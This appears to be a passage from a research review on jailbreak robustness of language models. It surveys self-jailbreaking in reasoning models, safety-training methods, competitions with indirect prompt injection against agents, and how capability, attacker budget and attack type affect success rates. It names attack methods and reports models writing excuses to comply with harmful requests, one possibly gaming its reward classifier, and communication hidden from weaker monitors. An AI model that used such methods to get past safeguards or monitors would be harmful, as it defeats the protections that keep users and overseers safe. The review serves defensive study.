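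Self-jailbreaking doesn't seem to result from a failure to recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models whether the requests were safe, the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers located two directions in the activations of the model that s1.1-7B was built from, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They then measured both models along these directions at the last token of each harmful request. The original model scored far below zero on compliance and s1.1-7B scored well above zero, so the training had made the model more compliant before it began reasoning.

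The model's excuses increased its compliance with harmful prompts. In 102 hand-checked cases, Yong and Bach stopped the model at an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one. The original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed either score by at most 0.2. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse caused the difference. Adding such excuses to harmful prompts could also jailbreak the original model and models from other families.

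This is good evidence that the excuses matter, but most of it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the regeneration test measured activations rather than final answers. Yong and Bach did restore refusals by pushing the activations towards "harmful" just after an excuse. However, a similar push made Maruyama and Pace's Olmo model refuse nearly everything, so more refusals don't by themselves show that a model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

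To fix this, Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to the 1,000 science and maths examples used for s1.1-7B, then repeated the training. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores on maths and science benchmarks. But the reasoning in about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

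Some evidence points the other way. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, attacked three reasoning models and three similar models without reasoning. The mean ASR was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others. The averages for each type of attack, in percent, are much less uniform:

| Attack | Number of tests | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
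| "Do anything now" role-play | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Tree of attacks (automated rewriting) | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Hidden terminal commands | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 |
| Web-page script injection | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

The reasoning models' 3-point advantage depends on how many tests there were of each attack type. If the seven types are weighted equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% against 44.4% for the other models. The three attacks that most resemble the jailbreaks in earlier sections (role-play, automated rewriting and the suffix) all worked better on the reasoning models. Their advantage came from attacks such as script injection, where the aim is to make the model output dangerous code for a web page.

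Even the large gap for automated rewriting varies by family. DeepSeek's ASR rose from 3.7% without reasoning to 81.5% with it, while Llama's fell from 48.1% to 25.9%. All six rates for this attack are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only 27 attempts per model. The DeepSeek gap is too big to be sampling error, but it comes from a single test.

The pairs aren't well matched either. The non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in code, and the Llama comparison is between a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model and a 70-billion-parameter Meta model. DeepSeek's two models are the same size, and its reasoning model had a lower average ASR (34.9% against 39.1%) despite doing so badly against automated rewriting. Overall, the study supports the claim that reasoning models have different weaknesses more strongly than the claim that they have fewer.

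### Training a model to abandon bad reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, began by making one model continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. With its own reasoning, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 64% of plain harmful requests. This rose to 79% when it continued from the reasoning of the least safe model in the group, and fell to 36% when it continued from that of the safest. The weights and the number of borrowed words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the content of the borrowed reasoning.

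Borrowed reasoning can also make a model less safe. A newer Qwen3 model was unsafe 5% of the time without it, but 23% and 16% of the time with reasoning from the two sources.

The researchers then developed a training method, RECAP, to address this weakness. During reinforcement learning, they began the model's reasoning for some prompts with a long flawed passage that led towards helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the flawed reasoning to earn it.

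Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with plain reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that might trigger a refusal, and 3,000 maths problems. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. The ASRs are 100 minus the published safety scores, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | Fortress ASR | XSTest (helpful answers to harmless prompts) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
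|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B original | 75.6 | 39.2 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| 8B plain RL | 27.1 | 31.1 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
| 8B RECAP | 11.3 | 13.2 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B original | 65.6 | 42.1 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| 14B plain RL | 22.4 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| 14B RECAP | 8.4 | 19.8 | 96.8 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

RECAP's ASR was about 15 points lower than plain reinforcement learning's, averaged over both models and both jailbreak tests. The 21% gain the paper reports is relative. On WildJailbreak, plain reinforcement learning, which also rewarded safe answers, produced most of the drop in ASR from the original model. But it made the 8B model noticeably less helpful on harmless prompts, and RECAP didn't. Maths scores held steady or rose slightly under RECAP, so making the models more robust doesn't seem to have weakened their reasoning.

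The 8B model also became more robust to attacks it hadn't been trained on. Gradient search succeeded 69.8% of the time on the original model, 29.0% after plain reinforcement learning and 11.9% after RECAP.

Peng and colleagues also tested checkpoints during training. On WildJailbreak, plain reinforcement learning was ahead at first, but its progress slowed and RECAP overtook it. A developer who compared the two methods at an early checkpoint would have chosen the one that later fell behind.

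### SafeWork-R1's joint training

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues more broadly that safety and capability can develop together. The lab started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads text and images, and gave it SFT on long reasoning. The lab then used reinforcement learning to improve general ability, followed by safety, values and general ability together. A later stage encouraged shorter reasoning.

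The lab sorted its jailbreaks into Wei and colleagues' two types, conflicting goals and gaps in safety training. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, conflicting goals, single prompt | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| ASR, conflicting goals, long conversation | 17.9 | 8.0 |
| ASR, gaps in safety training, single prompt | 24.1 | 7.3 |
| ASR, gaps in safety training, long conversation | 60.9 | 11.5 |
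| Olympiad problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

Reasoning and robustness both improved a lot, and the model also answered more of XSTest's harmless prompts (99.2%, up from 91.2%). But its IFEval score fell by 11.4 points, and the lab's description of this as "no significant drop" is hard to accept. If there is a trade-off between following instructions and refusing jailbreaks, as Amazon suggested, the model could have gained some of its robustness by becoming worse at following instructions.

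The judge is a bigger concern, because the lab scored the jailbreak tests with the same in-house safety classifier that supplied safety rewards during training. SafeWork-R1 may therefore have learned to write answers that this classifier accepts. Lab staff who read some of the conversations found that the classifier's scores did not fully reflect the harm in some answers. The true ASRs are probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

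The lab also plots checkpoints from training and reports that safety and general performance rose together. This is evidence that a developer can improve both in one pipeline, but the training rewarded both. The lab chose this order because it had seen safety tend to decline when a model was later trained on complex tasks. The lab also suggests that a more capable model understands risky requests better, but because the training was joint, that effect can't be separated from the effect of directly rewarding safe answers.

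### Considering harm or just thinking longer?

Reasoning seems to help when training has taught the model to deal with harm, and the length of the reasoning matters much less. Peng and colleagues' 14B model used about as many tokens after RECAP as after plain reinforcement learning. It reasoned for slightly longer on safety prompts and more briefly on maths. The Shanghai lab found that training for shorter reasoning improved scores on safety and value benchmarks.

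But training a model to reason about harm doesn't guarantee that it will resist jailbreaks. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data included safety prompts with written-out reasoning, yet the SFT checkpoint complied with most of the "do anything now" prompts. Perhaps the reasoning in those examples was poor, or the rest of the data outweighed its effect.

Latif and colleagues found another exception when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small maths-focused reasoning model, safer. They tested two training methods with the same reward, which penalised harmful content in both the reasoning trace and the answer. During training, both methods used a system prompt instructing the model to decide first whether a request was safe.

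One method, ESPG, tests many slightly altered copies of the weights and moves towards those that earn more reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. It cut the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, and maths accuracy hardly changed (93.0% to 92.5%). The other method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, left the unsafe rate at 15.2% and lowered maths accuracy to 88.0%. The two runs used different amounts of data, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. Still, both runs used the same instruction to consider harm, and the unsafe rate fell substantially only with ESPG.

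It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from reasoning at the moment of answering. In one of Peng and colleagues' attacks, the attacker replaced the model's entire reasoning with a flawed trace, and the model had to answer immediately, with no chance to correct it. The 8B RECAP model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the model trained with plain reinforcement learning. Much of its protection must therefore come from what it learned in training rather than from the reasoning it writes for each request.

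## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

The developers of RECAP and SafeWork-R1 trained their models to resist attacks, so their results can't show whether greater capability alone protects a model. Comparisons between finished models offer far more data on that question. Ren and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, when they analysed how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ren's team found more capable models harder to jailbreak with human-like attacks.

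Newer studies mostly find a relationship in the same direction, but its strength varies a lot. Capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rate (ASR) when people attack the leading models. It explains much more when language models are the attackers, though the result depends on the attacker's capability. Neither finding applies easily to checkpoints from a single training run.

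### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest test with human attackers from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, a shopping assistant has information that its user is 14, and the attacker tries to make it buy a gun. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

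Only some of these attacks were jailbreaks. In a direct attack, the user tries to get the agent to do something it should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a log file, and the user may be innocent. Direct attacks had an average ASR of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for indirect ones, so a model that is good at refusing harmful requests can evidently still follow hidden instructions.

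The organisers defined attack success rate as successes divided by user sessions. By that measure the published average is 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, presumably because a session often contained several attempts.

The organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks on 19 models. Models with higher scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, tended to resist more of the attacks, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't proportionally more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in attack success rate. This second comparison is a little unfair, because o4-mini wasn't in the competition, so none of the attacks had been chosen because they worked on it.

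The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an *R*² of 0.097 for the relation between model capability and jailbreak robustness, or a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude.

A follow-up competition found almost exactly the same correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. All the attacks were indirect, and most also had to stay hidden from the user. ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the correlation between ASR and GPQA score was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3).

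Thirteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so greater capability could be strongly associated with lower ASR or weakly associated with higher ASR. Dziemian and colleagues also switched off thinking for most of the models, while published GPQA scores often come from runs with it on, so a model's ASR and GPQA score may reflect different settings. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both had thinking on and both score around 85% on GPQA, yet their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%, so something other than capability must account for the difference.

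### Size without safety training

Companies train their models for safety in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of capability in a competition. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) by starting with models that had no safety training. They used Pythia, a family of open models that have the same training data and similar designs but range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each size for simple classification tasks, such as separating spam from ordinary email.

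The main attack used gradient search to find ten tokens that would flip the model's answer when added to the end of a text. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model couldn't appear fragile just because it was bad at the task.

Larger models were more robust to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% for the smallest model and below 20% for the largest. On spam, it was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer. Robustness improved most clearly with size in a separate test of Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already received safety training.

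Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

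Larger models also generalised somewhat better to attacks in new positions. When the attack tokens moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model size did well when the tokens moved to the beginning.

If a more capable checkpoint also learns more from each safety example, the same safety data should protect it better. This is a guess, because Howe and colleagues compared model sizes rather than checkpoints. The benefit would also apply only to capability gained before safety training. If a model learns to refuse during SFT and learns most of its maths in a later stage, the maths would bring no such benefit, because the safety examples came first.

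For each model size, Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker would need to keep ASR at 2% as the defender used more computation for adversarial training. The attacker's computation rose more slowly than the defender's at every size. If it grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to double it. Larger models were more favourable to the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking them would eventually take more computation than defending them. But no model they tested had reached that point, and the tests used spam classification, which is very different from refusing to explain how to make a weapon.

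### The attacker's capability counts too

Panfilov and colleagues varied the capability of both attackers and targets by pairing language models in more than 600 combinations, with 29 targets in all. Each attacker used four methods of writing and revising jailbreak prompts on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 tries per request. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

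More capable models were better attackers. Their average attack success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was strongest for the social science questions, perhaps because jailbreaking a model resembles persuading a person.

More capable models were also harder targets, but what mattered was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues measured it on the logit scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 80% to 90% counts as much as going from 40% to 60%. If *a* is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and *t* is the target's, the gap and the median fitted relation are:

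δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. The next table applies the formula to three targets, each facing three kinds of attacker. In the last column, the attacker improves from 60% to 77% to 90%, so δ stays the same.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR, attacker fixed at 60% | ASR, attacker equal to target | ASR, attacker keeps its lead |
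|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 31% | 65% |
| 60% | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| 80% | 8% | 31% | 65% |

Against a fixed attacker, targets look much safer as they improve. If the attacker improves by the same amount on the logit scale, δ and ASR don't change. A model that stays the same after release becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. If its score is 60% and the best available attacker improves from 60% to 80%, predicted ASR rises from 31% to 71%.

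The best attacker in the study scored only about 62%, so predictions for stronger attackers are extrapolations, including the forecast that human attackers will become less effective. For that forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and placed that person on a curve fitted only to language models. Human attackers also use tools. In one test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute used an algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed.

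A curve based on the targets' capability explains 83% of the variation in their vulnerability, but the fit looks better than it should because the researchers first removed four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability scores predicted. The researchers suggest that heavy safety training protected these models, which fits Llama 2's reputation for refusing too much. Leaving them out makes sense for describing a typical model, but they are the study's best evidence that a model can be robust without being very capable.

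Safety training could also explain part of the remaining trend. Newer models generally score higher on MMLU-Pro, and their developers have often put more work into safeguards, so the score may partly be a proxy for release date.

Panfilov and colleagues' results probably differ from the competitions' partly because they tested a wider range of models. Their targets ran from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, while the competitions tested mostly leading models. A correlation usually shrinks when one variable covers a narrower range. For example, height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public.

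### Investment in safeguards

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, thinks developers' effort explains robustness better than capability does. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Davies said that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but that targeted work has produced much larger gains. For one system, the team took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. For a system released six months later, the team took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

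Those two times come from one pair of systems and cover only biological misuse, which developers defend against unusually well. The team also broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. Hours of expert work can't be compared directly with the attack success rates behind the *R*² of 0.097.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so capability can't easily explain the thirtyfold difference. The subject of the request may explain part of it, since the UK AI Security Institute suggests that harmful requests are easier to block when they have fewer legitimate uses.

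Some of this protection comes from separate classifiers that companies run to check prompts and answers. These can block an attack even if the model would have complied, so a system can become harder to jailbreak from one release to the next even if the underlying model does not. A developer who tests a checkpoint without them measures only the robustness that training put into the weights.

A more capable model can make the outer safeguards less effective. In the institute's example, an attacker and the model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

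In 2026, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star, probably describing the same test, reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

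The research group FAR.AI has tested several companies' models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other weak model. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

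All four were their developers' flagship models, so a difference of more than 240 times between the weakest and the strongest is hard to attribute to capability alone. FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in layered defences. This fits Davies's view, but neither source measures how much each company invested, and four models are too few to separate the effect of investment from other differences between the companies.

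Even when comparing models from one company, it is difficult to separate the effect of capability from that of robustness training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both more capable and significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also gave Astra new robustness training, which could explain why it is harder to jailbreak.

Capability affects how much help an attacker gets once a jailbreak has worked. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much worse Claude models did on five benchmarks when jailbroken. Under role-play and similar attacks, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost a noticeable share of its performance, while Sonnet 4 and stronger models lost less than 10%. Jailbreaks written in complex ciphers reduced performance more, but the loss shrank gradually as models improved. If two checkpoints have the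 same attack success rate, an attacker will therefore usually get more useful help from the later one.

### When pooled data point the wrong way

Mixing several developers' models in one chart can reverse the trend that each developer sees. Suppose two developers have released two models each:

| Developer | Capability score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% |
| A | 50 | 55% |
| B | 70 | 20% |
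| B | 80 | 25% |

Each developer's more capable model is easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate (ASR) 5 percentage points higher than the developer's other model. But across all four models, capability and ASR have a correlation of −0.88, and the best-fitting line falls by 0.85 points for each extra point of capability. The line falls because B's models are both more capable and more robust than A's, perhaps because B spent more on safety training.

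If developer A used the pooled line to plan its next model, it would underestimate the ASR. At a capability score of 60, the pooled line predicts an ASR of 37.5%, while A's own trend predicts 60%. Subtracting each developer's averages before fitting the line recovers the true trend within developers, in which ASR rises by half a percentage point per point of capability.

Real model families don't necessarily behave like A and B. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Haiku had thinking on and the other two didn't, so even this comparison isn't quite clean. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier.

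Google's newer model was also harder to jailbreak. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks, at most 369 under the selection rules, had been chosen because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again and were excluded, that model's rate would still be about 36%.

Within these families, the more capable model was usually more robust, but Tülu 3 and the direct-answer version of Olmo 3 became easier to jailbreak during the later stages of post-training. Successive releases can differ in their pretraining, safety data and size, and the developer can redo the safety training on a better model each time. A later checkpoint instead starts from the weights of an earlier one, and the training between them may have consisted only of more maths.

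In Tülu 3's results, the rewriting attack, which relies on a language model, succeeded nearly twice as often after RLVR as after SFT, although harmless rewrites may account for some of the rise. If Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve applied within a training run, an attacking model of fixed ability should have succeeded less often against each more capable checkpoint.

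## Does the answer depend on the attack and on the attacker's budget?

The Tülu 3 results come from attacks with up to ten tries per request. A different attack, or a different number of tries, can reverse which of two models looks more robust. The clearest example is the comparison between Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and SafeRL, a version its developers trained further to resist jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 75% for rewriting attacks and from 86% to 83% for template attacks, but raised it from 36% to 67% for gradient search. The average over the three attacks rose slightly, from 73% to 75%.

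### Measuring the attacker's effort

Ten tries with one attack can take far more computation than ten tries with another. One step of gradient search runs the target model on 128 candidate prompts, while one try with a template runs it once. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot risk against computation, which they count in basic arithmetic operations.

In their tests, a trial is one attack on one harmful request, and it stops at the first success. If *N* trials each get a budget of λ tries, the risk is:

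*R*(λ) = (number of trials that succeed within λ tries) / *N*

This is just the ASR counted by request. The average computation per trial is:

*C*(λ) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c* × min(λ, *t*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the try on which trial *i* first succeeds (infinite if it never does), and *c* is the compute used by one try. In the paper, *c* can also vary during an attack. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*PL* operations to process *L* tokens. The compute for a try includes the operations of the target model, the judge and, in the rewriting attack, the model that rewrites the prompt.

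A risk-compute curve plots *R*(λ) against *C*(λ) for each budget. The computation to 50% risk is the smallest *C*(λ) at which *R*(λ) reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does.

Suppose an attack is run in four trials and each try takes 3 trillion operations. One trial succeeds on the first try, one on the second, one on the fourth, and one never succeeds. With a budget of two tries, two of the four trials succeed, so the risk is 50%. The first trial uses one try and the others use two each, for a total of seven tries and 21 trillion operations, or 5.25 trillion per trial. The curve therefore passes through 50% at 5.25 trillion operations. It ends at 75% and 12.75 trillion operations, with a budget of ten tries.

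The attacker used 21 trillion operations and got two successes, so the average was 10.5 trillion operations per successful jailbreak, not 5.25 trillion.

The 50% threshold is also abrupt, because a model that ends at 49% is treated as needing infinite computation, while one that ends at 50% gets a finite number. The absolute totals are also hard to reproduce. By the paper's formula, one call to its judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, should take about 29 trillion operations. Yet the paper reports that templates need only 8.2 trillion operations to reach 50% risk on its smallest model. Comparisons between models under the same attack are more reliable than the totals, though an error in counting the judge's computation would distort the comparisons too.

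The paper's other summary figure, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. But its formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives an average risk rather than a rate. The published values are rates, so they don't match that formula.

Extra attempts don't help equally on every task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results for indirect prompt injections on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must have had a chance far below the average.

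### Qwen3-4B before and after safety training

The table shows the HarmBench results, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Computation to 50% risk, before | Computation to 50% risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189.0 |

The 95% intervals for the ASRs are at most ±2 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the large changes. JailbreakBench gave nearly the same results, except that the template ASR went from 83% to 84%.

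Under the rewriting attack, the original model is more robust at small budgets and SafeRL is more robust at larger ones. A tester with a very small budget would therefore have concluded that the safety training made the model less robust. The attack starts with the unmodified request, so testing at the smallest budgets is close to testing with plain requests.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained their model with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, then tested it on the same collection's evaluation set. With thinking off, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to one judge and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to another. In the same mode, the model's AIME 2025 score fell from 19.1% to 18.2%, and its score on a coding benchmark rose from 26.4% to 27.7%. Taken alone, these results suggest that the training made the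 model much more robust with almost no loss of capability.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise under gradient search to a mismatch between the attack and SafeRL's training. SafeRL learned from jailbreaks written in ordinary language, while gradient search produces strange strings, such as fragments of code. This would explain why the training gave no protection against gradient search, but not why the model became less resistant than the original, which had none of this training.

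The reward may help explain this result. Unsafe answers scored −10 or lower, refusals scored −5 or lower, and other answers got a helpfulness rating, so SafeRL learned to avoid outright refusals, even of harmful requests. Gradient search looks for added text that makes an answer more likely to start with "Sure, here is", and it may find such text more easily when the model has already learned not to open with a refusal. The developers also trained a version rewarded only for safety, which refused about 97% of prompts with thinking off. Running gradient search on both versions would help test this explanation.

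The judge may also have marked some of SafeRL's safe answers as unsafe. SafeRL's reward favoured safe answers that still engage with the request, but the judge was instructed to count an answer as safe only if it refuses without giving any harmful details or sticks to a clearly harmless reading of the request. This should raise SafeRL's ASR under all three attacks, though, so it can't easily explain why ASR rose by 31 points under one attack and fell by 23 under another.

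The gradient search was also very short. It started from a string of 20 exclamation marks, and in one of the paper's examples, several remained after ten steps. A longer search might have jailbroken the original model much more often and narrowed the gap.

### Larger models and cheaper attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. For gradient search, the computation needed to reach 50% risk rose from 20.0 trillion operations on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 399.7 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter model, a factor of 20. For templates, it rose from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion, a factor of only 2.8.

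Most of the 20-fold increase comes from model size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of gradient search takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the attack succeeds in the same number of steps. The drop in ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists this attack more. But its ASR under templates was still 94%, compared with 99% for the smaller model. An attacker who can choose the method will use templates, so the extra resistance to gradient search gives little protection in practice.

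Checkpoints from one run all have the same number of parameters, so model size doesn't distort comparisons between them, but answer length still can. A later checkpoint that writes longer chains of reasoning uses more computation per attempt, so it can look harder to attack even if it refuses no more often.

### What an average conceals

Three attacks are a small sample of those available. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge. Against GPT-5.1, the average ASR was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time.

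GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked the most robust by far, with an average attack success rate of 9.1%, and half the attacks never succeeded. But an attack that hides the request in a puzzle for the model to decode succeeded 82% of the time, and one that presents the request as a crime report succeeded 51.1%. Leaving out these two attacks would have lowered the average to 5.0% and hidden the model's worst weaknesses.

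The two models are also vulnerable to different attacks. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. The best way of searching for a jailbreak also varied by model. On GPT-4, attacks that used the model's replies to improve the prompt had an average ASR of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for those that drew many candidates and kept the best. On GPT-5.1, the first type averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.

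Some of the zeros could be artefacts of the attack code, which AI agents wrote from the published papers. The agents' versions typically came within about 6 points of the original results, but one was off by 16. Each attack also ran with its own default settings, so their budgets differed.

An update to a model can change its resistance to one attack much more than to another. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Claude models using 7,826 harmful requests. The tree search in the table rewrites a prompt repeatedly and keeps the most promising versions, while the persuasion attack rewords the request once.

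| Attack | Opus 4.8 ASR | Fable 5 ASR | Fable 5.1 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attack success rate rose by about three-quarters under tree search and 18-fold under persuasion. Part of both increases is due to Fable 5 giving no reply more often. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 12.1% under tree search and from 0.7% to 9.5% under persuasion. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

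The Nova 2 versions with similar averages but different weaknesses fit this pattern. A developer who tracks one average over training could miss a change like the one between the two Fable models, especially if most test prompts use old templates. Fixed templates and encodings succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on both models that Franco tested with them, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference.

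### Attacks that fit an older model

Replaying the prompts that broke an early checkpoint makes later checkpoints look more robust than they are, a bias that OpenAI also noted in its GPT-6 Astra tests. Chance alone can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of working on either of two equally robust checkpoints. A tester keeps the 200 or so that worked on the first and replays them on the second, where about 40 work. ASR then seems to have dropped from 100% to 20%.

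Rerunning the 200 prompts on the first checkpoint would reveal this kind of luck, because they would work only about 20% of the time there too. It wouldn't correct for prompts that exploit a real weakness specific to the first checkpoint, and rewriting and gradient search look for exactly those prompts.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an algorithm to evolve a new collection of attacks for each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models, then replayed each collection on the other three. Attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model they were evolved for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time when replayed on another. On Gemma 4, attacks evolved for Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for attacks evolved for Gemma 4 itself.

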